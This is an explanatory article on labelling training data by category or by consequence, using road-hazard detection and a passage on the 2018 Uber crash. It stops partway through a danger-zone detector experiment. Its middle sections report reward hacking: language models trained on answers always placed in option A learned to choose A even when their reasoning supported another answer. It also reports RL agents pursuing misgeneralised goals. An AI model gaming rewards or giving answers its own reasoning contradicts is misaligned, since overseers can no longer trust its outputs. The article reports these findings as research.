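# Labelling training data by consequence or by category

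## What is the difference between a category label and a consequence label?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph of a road, with a training label, the answer the program should give. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes a training set as N pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y the label, and the finished model as a function f that turns any x into a prediction. If the possible labels form a fixed set, the program is a classifier.

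A classifier starts out guessing. For each training example a loss function L scores how far the guess f(x) lies from the label y, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring down the average over all n examples:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls this average the empirical risk. The formula includes the label, so a designer who rewrites the labels gives the model a different task, even if every photograph stays the same.

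A category label assigns a case to one of a list of kinds, such as "barrel" for a photograph or "harassment" for a message, while a consequence label describes what the case would lead to, such as "would damage the vehicle if it drove on".

The choice of label matters most for things missing from the training data. A model generalises when it answers correctly on inputs it did not train on. This is easier for a new instance of a familiar kind, such as another barrel on another road, than for a novel case, which belongs to a kind absent from training. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes interpolation, where the input resembles the training data and neural networks generally do well, from extrapolation, where it does not and failure is "almost guaranteed". Advocates of consequence labels hope that a well-chosen label will make failure less likely.

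### Bags, barrels and a mattress

Suppose a car approaches an empty plastic bag in its lane, an identical bag full of rubble, a steel barrel in the lane, and another barrel on the verge. A sensible driver avoids the full bag and the barrel in the lane, and ignores the other two. A classifier trained on category labels groups the objects as two bags and two barrels. Its training photographs of barrels are exemplars, concrete examples that stand for their category, and a barrel on the verge is as good an exemplar as one in the lane.

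A real vehicle can still function with category labels, because its planning software also has the barrel's position and the car's speed, and can combine them with the word "barrel" to decide whether to brake. But somebody must have written an entry for every kind of object that specifies how the software should respond to it.

*Safety4DM* (Levering et al., 2026), one of the first systematic studies of road risks, used an image classifier to recognise eight types of event: four natural hazards (floods, snow, landslides and fallen trees), fires, crashes, collapsed roads and stray animals. A mattress that has fallen off a van fits none of these types. The driving dataset *nuScenes* (2020) has general classes for debris and for animals, but its detection task maps both to "void", so a detector built for that task has no class for a mattress or a deer.

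Such lists rest on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption, that no classes exist besides those in the data. A classifier with only "bag" and "barrel" to choose from has to label the mattress as one or the other. One fix, described in *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), is to whitelist the classes expected in ordinary traffic, such as cars and trucks, and count every other object as a hazard. This flags the mattress, but it also flags the harmless empty bag.

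Consequence labels are based on an object's effect on traffic. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety datasets, says that any obstacle in the vehicle's path deserves attention if it impedes safe and normal traffic, "regardless of the semantic category".

### Where consequence labels come from

A photograph of a barrel does not show the crash that might follow, so the label has to come from somewhere else.

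A judged label is a prediction by a person or a model. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a dataset of road scenes from Bangladesh, gives each image both kinds of label by assigning it one of twelve hazard categories and assessing the severity and timing of the risk. In *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025), a language model reads descriptions of a traffic scene and ranks the objects in it from most to least hazardous. Both people and models can judge only from the visible evidence, though. A closed bag of rubble looks much like a closed bag of leaves, and a wrong guess adds label noise, the general term for errors in training labels.

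A computed label comes from a formula or a simulation. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) projected a virtual danger zone onto the road ahead of a car in a driving simulator. They set the zone's width to suit the lane. Its depth in metres is twice the car's speed in metres per second, plus a fixed minimum distance, and it swings with the steering angle. They labelled an object "harmful" if its base overlapped the zone by more than a set threshold, and "harmless" otherwise. When the car speeds up from 5 to 15 metres per second, the zone's reach past the minimum distance grows from 10 metres to 30, so the label of a barrel 20 metres past the minimum changes from "harmless" to "harmful".

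The formula doesn't depend on what the object is, which is its attraction but also means that a shopping bag in the zone gets the same label as a barrel. Taha and colleagues acknowledge that the nature of an object affects the harm it does, and offer the zone as a proof of concept. Position is a measurable proxy for the outcome that matters. Height can also serve as a proxy. In *Lost and Found*, a study of lost cargo on roads, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) say that size and material determine how hazardous an object in the driving corridor is, but they treat some very flat objects, lower than 5 centimetres, as non-hazardous. A thin plank with nails in it could therefore be labelled non-hazardous.

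A measured label is a recorded outcome. In April 2026, a piece of debris flew over the median of a highway in San Mateo, California, and landed in the lane of a Waymo robotaxi. The crash report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), lists a speed of 63 miles per hour and an outcome of property damage with no reported injury. Pairing that entry with camera footage from the seconds before would produce a measured label without anyone having to guess the debris's weight. However, a label like this requires a collision to happen first.

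These are the labels each scheme would give the five objects. The formula is the danger zone, and all the objects are close enough that their position across the road determines whether they are in it.

| Object | Category label (list: bag, barrel) | Judged label | Computed label | Measured label, if the car drove on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bag in lane | bag | harmless | harmful | no damage |
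| Bag of rubble in lane | bag | harmful, if the judge can tell it is full | harmful | damage |
| Steel barrel in lane | barrel | harmful | harmful | damage |
| Barrel on verge | barrel | harmless | harmless | no damage |
| Mattress in lane | no correct label | probably harmful | harmful | unknown until a car hits one |

Under the danger-zone scheme, "harmful" is a correct label for the mattress, but a classifier with no mattresses in its training data may not predict it. Only an experiment can show whether it does.

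### Harm to whom, and compared with what?

The label "would damage the vehicle" is incomplete without a condition. A barrel in the lane does no damage to a car whose driver brakes, so someone labelling only what happened on that drive would mark the barrel harmless. Taha and colleagues supply the condition by defining a harmful object as one that might harm the vehicle or its surroundings if the vehicle does not react appropriately. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen under conditions that may never hold.

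Whether an action counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires any question about harm to specify a default action for comparison, a causal model of the situation and a measure of how good each outcome is. The default need not be "do nothing". *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives the example of a customer who keeps money he might have left as a tip. The waiter would have been better off with the tip, but in countries where nobody expects one, it is reasonable to take "no tip" as the default. The customer has then failed to benefit the waiter but has not harmed him.

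Labelling a mattress on the road by its consequence requires specifying what the car does and what the result is compared with. The natural choice is that the car holds its speed and course. The result might be compared with driving in an empty lane, but if it is compared with swerving into oncoming traffic, driving over the mattress looks like the safe option.

A consequence label also has to specify who or what is harmed. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a driverless shuttle that braked for a fallen traffic cone, apparently lost it in a blind spot, moved off and crushed it. A label for property damage would count the cone, but a label for passenger injury would not. The label also needs thresholds for severity, since a scratch and a death are both harm, and for time. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated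 Vehicles* (2026) calls an interaction "risky" if a potential hazard exists before the event begins, and "dangerous" if the hazard then materialises. Every dangerous case is therefore also risky, but many risky cases never become dangerous.

A fully specified consequence label might be "would cause damage needing repair, or injury to anyone in or near the vehicle, within five seconds, if the vehicle held its speed and course, compared with an empty lane". Annotators will usually work with something shorter, and each will fill in whatever the instructions omit. Two careful people can then label the same barrel differently even if they agree on all the facts.

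### Labels that only look like consequence labels

Merging categories produces a broader category label, not a consequence label. "Barrel or rock" covers more objects than "barrel", but it is still a list of objects, and it leaves out others, such as a mattress. A useful test is whether the label can change when the object stays the same but its circumstances change. If a barrel rolls from the verge into the lane and its label cannot change, it is a category label.

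The classes that Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) propose in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* are close to the border between category and consequence labels. They derived the classes from German traffic law, merging objects towards which a driver has the same duties, and then split obstacles by whether a collision would be likely to injure someone. This split resembles a consequence label, and because it is based on rigidity and size, an annotator could apply it to an object that isn't on any list. But Mori and colleagues leave out the vehicle's speed and any relations between objects that change over time, so a barrel on the verge and a barrel in the lane stay in one class, which records the typical consequence of hitting that kind of object. The tags in *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) depend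 more on the situation. A static object on the vehicle's intended path is "passable" if the vehicle can drive over it and "impassable" if it has to steer round it.

The word "harm" in a label does not make it a consequence label either. *Shieldstral* (2026), a safety classifier for text, uses category labels from a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of harm types against which a classifier checks content. The training list has entries such as "Violence & Physical Harm" and "Criminal Activity & Illegal", while the evaluation list divides criminal activity into property crime, cybercrime and drug crimes. A message about selling drugs therefore gets a different label under each list, although its consequences would be the same.

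Rule-breaking is the other common stand-in for consequence. *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 3,006 images from roads, building sites and warehouses, each paired with safety rules that the scene might comply with or violate. It defines a hazard as any violation. Under its annotation guide, a worker without the required protective equipment violates the fire-risk rule even if he handles the fire safely, and a single box on a warehouse floor is also a violation. These labels may suit a safety inspector, but a violation doesn't mean that anyone would get hurt. Accidents can also happen without a prior violation, such as when a driver who has broken no rule hits a barrel in the lane.

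### What makes a case new

A mattress is a new kind of object, like the fox in Tamang and colleagues' example, which appears before a classifier trained on cats and dogs. They call this semantic shift. They contrast it with covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same, as when a familiar dog appears in a raincoat. Whether a mattress causes semantic or covariate shift depends on the labels. If the labels are "bag" and "barrel", neither fits the mattress, and it needs a new one. If they are "harmful" and "harmless", one of them already fits, and the mattress is only an unfamiliar input. Having a label that fits helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it. Models also fail on unfamiliar inputs, often because they rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but not elsewhere.

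The advantage can reverse when a familiar object appears in new circumstances. If every barrel in the training photographs stood on the verge and the car now meets one in its lane, a category classifier may well still recognise it as a barrel. But the correct consequence label is no longer "harmless", so a consequence classifier that learned to associate barrels with that label will get it wrong.

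New kinds of harm are a problem for both kinds of label. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that at least two Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks on 4 July 2026 and that one of the cars caught fire. Suppose that every damaging object in a training set had caused a dent or a puncture. The label "would damage the vehicle" covers fire, but nothing in the data would connect a small, light object with fire. A leaking barrel whose fumes made the passengers ill without damaging the car would fall outside the label.

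How new a case is also depends on how finely someone has divided the known categories. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of action recognition, gives the example of a system that can recognise zoo animals and is then shown a thylacine, a marsupial popularly called the Tasmanian tiger. Whether the thylacine counts as novel or as a sort of tiger depends on the definition of a zoo animal. Experiments have the same problem. A held-out category test removes whole categories from training and then tests on them, which Valdenegro-Toro describes as a simple way to get unfamiliar data from a single dataset. Pinggera and colleagues did something similar with individual objects, and nine of the 35 in their test set never appear in training. But a model trained on sofas and cushions is already partly prepared for a mattress, so a good score on "unseen objects" means little unless we know which similar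 objects stayed in the training set.

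## Why might consequence labels carry over to new cases, and when can they not?

A car's software has to turn a photograph x of the road into an estimate of harm, say the repair bill to expect if the car holds its speed and course. One route goes through categories. A classifier outputs p(c|x), the probability that the object in the photograph belongs to class c, and somebody supplies a table h(c) with the average harm done by each class. The estimate multiplies each entry in the table by its probability and adds up the results:

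Ĥ(x) = Σ p(c|x) · h(c), over all listed classes c

Suppose nine in ten bags are empty and do no damage, while the tenth holds rubble and does €1,000 of damage. Half of all barrels stand in the lane, where hitting one costs €4,000, and half stand on the verge, where they cost nothing. The entry for a bag is then €100 and the entry for a barrel €2,000. If the classifier gives a photograph a 95% chance of showing a barrel and a 5% chance of showing a bag, the estimate is 0.95 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 100, or €1,905. This is close to the average cost for barrels but far from the cost of any single barrel, which is either €4,000 or nothing.

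The true expected harm, given everything in the photograph, is

E[H|x] = Σ p(c|x) · E[H|x, c]

where H is the harm, and E[H|x, c] is the harm to expect from an object of class c that looks like this one and lies where this one lies. The two formulas agree if harm does not depend on x once we know c, so that E[H|x, c] equals h(c) for every class the photograph might show. If harm does depend on x, they agree only when the errors for different classes happen to cancel.

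Designers can loosen this condition with a table h(c, s), where s is the object's position and the car's speed. The barrel on the verge then correctly gets €0, but the bag of rubble still gets the average for bags in the lane, even if it visibly sags.

The true formula also needs a term for every class an object could belong to, and the table has none for a mattress. The classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the listed classes, so it might give the mattress a 70% chance of being a bag and a 30% chance of being a barrel. The estimate is then €670, a weighted average of bag and barrel damage that doesn't account for the damage a mattress would do. Adding an "other" class doesn't help much, because a mattress and a loose sheet of newspaper would share one damage figure.

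A direct predictor g(x) does not use the table. It trains on photographs paired with the harm itself, H, and if its loss function is the squared error (g(x) − H)², the function with the lowest expected loss is E[H|x]. It has no list of categories that a new case could fall outside, and it can give the sagging bag and the flat bag different values.

This argument for consequence labels is sound but limited. If no training photograph shows a mattress, g could take any value on photographs of mattresses without changing the average loss.

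### When the new label is the old label

If a training set contains only harmful barrels and harmless bags, labelling it by category (1 for "barrel", 0 for "bag") gives the same numbers as labelling it by consequence (1 for "harmful", 0 for "harmless"). The loss function uses only the numbers, so training once with each set of labels, with the same starting values and the same photographs in the same order, produces the same network both times. The "barrel" network and the "harmful" network therefore give the same output for a new object such as a mattress.

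This is the main objection to consequence labels, and where its premise holds I can see no answer to it from the labels alone.

 

A designer can check for the problem before training by seeing whether an example's category always determines its consequence label. If it does, the consequence labels add no information, and replacing the categories with fewer consequence labels, for example fifty with two, loses information.

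Training cases that share a category but have different labels help distinguish between rules that would otherwise fit the data equally well. The table below compares four training cases with four rules that a network might learn, then applies each rule to a mattress.

| Case | Correct label | Rule: barrel | Rule: barrel in the lane | Rule: heavy | Rule: heavy and in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
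| Steel barrel in lane | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Empty bag in lane | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Steel barrel on verge | harmless | harmful (wrong) | harmless | harmful (wrong) | harmless |
| Bag of rubble in lane | harmful | harmless (wrong) | harmless (wrong) | harmful | harmful |
| Mattress in lane (not in training) | harmful | harmless (wrong) | harmless (wrong) | harmful | harmful |

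All four rules fit the first two cases. Adding the barrel on the verge eliminates two of them, but "barrel in the lane" still fits, and it mislabels the mattress. Only the bag of rubble eliminates that rule. So it matters why the label varies within a category. Barrels in different places teach a network about position. To label a new kind of object correctly, the network needs examples of familiar objects whose harm differs because of their own properties, such as weight.

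Under category labels, the two extra cases would eliminate none of these mistakes, because the barrel on the verge would still be labelled "barrel" and the bag of rubble would still be labelled "bag". The difference must also be visible. If a harmful bag and a harmless one look identical, the network can at best predict the average.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the tie formally for agents, which are programs that choose actions. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both make the same behaviour optimal in every situation that training covers. The paper's lemma is that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other situations. The lemma doesn't establish which goal the agent will end up with.

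### Which rule a network picks

Ties between rules that fit the training data equally well matter because experiments since 2020 show that training often settles on a rule the designer didn't intend.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". Their simplest example is a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted the data: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network used position, and when the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. They note that a convolutional network, a type that looks for the same patterns all over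 an image, could not have taken this shortcut, even with the same labels. So when several rules fit the labels, the network's design can affect which one it learns.

Practical systems also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A road-hazard model could fail in the same way if most photographs of harmful objects came from one camera.

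Even which shortcut a model learns can depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting values. The 50 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Their accuracy varied much more on heavily pixelated versions, averaging 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The results of ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

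These results come from tests on pixelated photographs and new cameras, so they don't measure how a hazard model would classify a new kind of object, such as a mattress. They do undermine the usual practice of choosing a model by its accuracy. Two hazard models with the same accuracy on bags and barrels may have learned different rules, and a developer cannot tell from that accuracy which rule each model learned.

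The closest parallel to a consequence label comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. This reward depended on an outcome and was correct in every level. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent trying to reach the end earned the same reward as one trying to reach the coin.

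When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They also tried an end wall that the character could pass through, and the agent kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. This suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

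The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a model is an imperfect proxy. The danger-zone formula in the previous section is a misspecified target because it marks an empty shopping bag as harmful. Misgeneralisation can occur even when every harm label is correct, for example if every barrel in the training data is harmful.

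It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in 108 maze agents trained on coloured shapes.

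Brown and Young also trained most of their agents on two goals in turn. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about whatever was new in the second. The experiments used small mazes, but they suggest that if a finished category classifier is retrained briefly on consequence labels, the old distinctions may still affect its answers.

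### How many tie-breaking cases are enough?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. This is encouraging for consequence labels, since nobody can photograph every kind of harmful bag. However, the coin itself never changed, so the agent only had to cope with new positions, not new objects.

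Other tasks need more tie-breaking cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a small number may not be enough. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour, and scale the reward to run from 0 to 1. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops some small margin ε short of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at an agent that follows the proxy everywhere.

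The same arithmetic applies to labels. If one in 200 training photographs shows a barrel on the verge or a bag of rubble, and the rest show harmful barrels and harmless bags, the rule "barrel means harmful" is 99.5% accurate, which might well satisfy a developer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied α, the share of levels that separate the goals, from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. In two of the games, agents trained in the standard way followed the proxy until α reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The share needed therefore varies by game, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun was too low for two of these three.

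They also tested a remedy that gives more training time to levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, this cut the necessary share from about 10% to 1% or less. Their most flexible version, which could calculate the best achievable score exactly, performed well in all three games at every share above zero. For road hazards, the equivalent would be to train more often on the bags and barrels that the model gets most wrong. However, the method relies on the reward being right in those rare cases, and a mislabelled barrel would also look like a model error.

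When designers can't collect tie-breaking cases, they can sometimes create them. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this for reward models, which score another model's outputs during that model's training and can learn to favour length or neat formatting. They altered the surface features of preferred answers but kept the content, measured how much the score shifted, and gave less weight to examples where it shifted a lot. For the smaller of two models, accuracy on the hardest comparisons in one benchmark rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. This approach only works for shortcuts that designers already suspect. For example, they can repaint the barrels in images if they suspect that a hazard model relies on barrel colour.

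### Do larger models settle ties better?

A model already trained on text about barrels and mattresses might be expected to do better than a small network trained from scratch, and some do. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and always choosing A earned the same reward. The paper then tested the models on 135 questions with the answers shuffled.

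Llama 3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, while a copy trained on shuffled answers got 82% right. The larger models in another family, Qwen2.5, mostly kept solving the problems. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than one of the Qwen2.5 models that mostly kept solving them.

A model can work out the right answer and still give the one that the tied reward favoured. On about 66% of the test questions, Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option, according to a language model acting as judge. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning. Similarly, a hazard model may contain the information that mattresses are heavy and still output "harmless" because a mattress isn't a barrel.

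Vision models show a similar limit. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models that link images with text, to see how much they relied on cues such as backgrounds. Models trained on more data did somewhat better, but those trained on carefully selected datasets beat those trained on unfiltered datasets of the same size by up to 25% on accuracy for the group of images they handled worst.

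### What fine categories teach

Category labels have the advantage of conveying more about each example when the list of categories is long. A label drawn from 21,843 equally common classes carries about 14 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no label.

In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) measured how the level of detail in pretraining labels affects performance on a later task. They pretrained the same type of network on ImageNet21k, a large collection of photographs, using finer or coarser versions of its labels. They then trained each network further on a standard task with 1,000 classes and compared the results.

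| Number of classes in pretraining | Accuracy on the 1,000-class task |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |
| No pretraining on ImageNet21k | 77.91% |

Pretraining on the larger collection was worse than leaving it out when the labels had 519 classes or fewer. This is weaker evidence against two-valued labels than it first appears, because the final task was itself to name objects in fine detail, which favours networks trained on fine-grained labels.

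A second experiment is closer to hazard detection because its final task was to sort photographs of living things into only 11 broad groups. Every network was pretrained on the same images, and only the pretraining labels differed. Detailed biological labels helped once there were more than about a hundred classes, but the benefit shrank when the classes became too fine. Random labels did worst. Labels made by grouping similar-looking images worked better if each group fell within one of the 11 final classes. Detail therefore helps when it is relevant to the final task, whereas labelling barrels by manufacturer, for example, would add detail but probably very little information about damage.

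The same team explained the benefit mathematically in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024). They analysed a simple two-layer network and divided the features of an image into common ones, shared by a whole broad class, and rare ones, specific to a subclass. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs can rely on ear shape, but it then fails on a close-up of fur that shows no ears. If the labels name breeds, the network has to learn the features that set each breed apart, and some of those are visible in the close-up. The team proved that, under their assumptions, the error rate on such hard images is substantial after training on coarse labels and small after training on fine ones.

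One of those assumptions is that every subclass belongs wholly to one broad class, as every poodle is a dog. For road objects, this would mean that every type of barrel is always harmful and every type of bag always harmless, as in the tied training set. The proof then supports using category labels, because the consequence label adds no information and the model learns more features from the finer category label. If some bags are harmful and others are not, the proof no longer applies, and the consequence label contains information that the category label lacks.

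A designer can use both kinds of label. A network can learn its features from thousands of categories and then train on consequences. Hong and colleagues studied this fine-to-coarse order. Brown and Young found that early goals can persist, which is a reason to test the trained network on new objects rather than assume that the second stage has replaced what it learned in the first.

### Categories that hide the dangerous cases

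Medical imaging offers an example of a category that mixes cases differing greatly in danger. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The paper measured the model's performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

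The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist then sorted the pneumothorax cases by whether the X-ray showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the model's strong results on them dominated the overall figure. The model did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually benign.

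Advocates of finer categories can take this result as evidence that the label "pneumothorax" was too coarse, since splitting it into treated and untreated cases would have exposed the problem. But advocates of consequence labels can argue that the model failed because the label ignored danger. A label such as "needs urgent treatment" would have made most of the X-rays with drains negative examples, so the model could not have used a drain as a cue for a positive answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not train a model on such a label, and it might have introduced other shortcuts.

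Splitting categories also requires knowing where to split them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that relabelling by hand protects only against the subclasses its author thinks of, and that new treatments and diseases can make any list out of date. Later training methods improve results on the worst-performing group instead of the average, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they typically assume developers can already identify the groups. In medical imaging, the necessary records are often incomplete, and the groups on which a model fails may not match anything recorded. A consequence label avoids this difficulty because whoever records that a patient deteriorated doesn't need to know the patient's subclass.

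### How people use goals and relations

"Things that would damage the car" is an odd category because its members, such as a barrel, a mattress and a bag of rubble, look little alike. In 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described groupings like this, which he called ad hoc categories. People put them together to serve a goal, as with things to sell at a garage sale. He found that people regard some members as better examples than others, just as they do with ordinary categories like fruit or furniture, but that the links in memory between ad hoc categories and their members were much weaker.

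In *Relational labeling unlocks inert knowledge*, Jamrozik and Gentner (2020) found in two experiments that labels can strengthen such links. They studied relational categories, whose members share a pattern of relations rather than an appearance. A positive feedback loop, for example, can occur in a sound system or in a warming climate. "Would damage the vehicle" is also relational, since it depends on the object, the car and how they meet.

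In the first experiment, 251 people read a set of short passages, spent 15 minutes on an unrelated task and then read a second set. For each new passage, they wrote down any earlier ones it reminded them of. Each of the ten test passages had one earlier partner from the same field, such as medicine, and another with the same underlying pattern, such as inoculation. Without labels, people recalled an average of 4.6 partners from the same field and only 1.6 with the same pattern.

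Some participants saw a sentence with each passage in the first set that named its pattern, such as "This is an example of inoculation." They recalled 3.2 passages with the same pattern if the label came before the passage and 3.4 if it came after, about twice as many as people without labels, but their recall of passages from the same field fell to between 2.5 and 2.8.

The second experiment, with 114 people, compared these labels with ones that named the field, such as "This is an example from anatomy". Pattern labels on the first set raised recall of matching patterns from 2.4 to 4.3. Field labels had no reliable effect on recall of passages from the same field. Jamrozik and Gentner propose that people already store a story's objects and setting in much the same way each time, so naming them adds little, but store relations differently from one context to the next unless a label draws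 attention to the pattern.

Advocates of consequence labels hope for this effect, in which the same experience, stored under a different kind of label, becomes useful in a case that looks nothing like it. The comparison with machines is limited because the participants were recalling passages, not classifying new objects, and the label pointed them to a concept they already had, inoculation. A network that starts from random numbers receives "harmful" only as a 1 in a column, and has to learn the concept from whichever bags and barrels carry that 1. A model trained on text may already have something like the concept, which is one reason to give it a description of the class in words.

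## Do danger labels help vehicles with objects they have never seen?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second), but never classified her as a pedestrian.

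The software put every object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and from the object's earlier positions. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

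| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
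| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the system changed her class, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown this. Even the right class might not have been enough, because the system's design made no allowance for jaywalkers and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

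Several other failures did not involve categories. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than its limit allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her.

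Uber's fix kept the categories but changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Whether a danger label would have done better depends on the label. The danger-zone formula from the first section labels an object harmful if it overlaps a zone ahead of the car about as wide as the lane. The pedestrian reached the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, so until then the formula would have labelled her "harmless". A classifier that reproduced the formula perfectly would have flagged her only about 0.3 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The label "the car would hit this if both kept moving" would have changed to "harmful" much sooner, but a model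 can't predict that label without estimating where she was going.

### A detector trained on danger zones

Taha and colleagues, who devised the danger zone, tested it on objects that were not in their model's training data. They collected data in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car drove itself around several towns in varied weather. Every 0.3 seconds they saved a camera image and a lidar scan, which measures distances with laser light. The training set had 33,802 samples and about 227,000 labelled objects, including vehicles, pedestrians and static props. Fewer than 6% of the objects were harmful.

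The model was an adapted version of BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data. It also received the car's speed and steering angle but not the zone's coordinates, so it had to learn the boundary from the labels.

The held-out category test included 11 new kinds of object: a barrel, a mailbox, a construction cone, a container, a cloth container, an advertisement, a hay bale, a shopping bag, a map table, a cardboard box and a newspaper box. These appeared 1,043 times as harmful objects and 16,268 times as harmless ones, alongside familiar objects.

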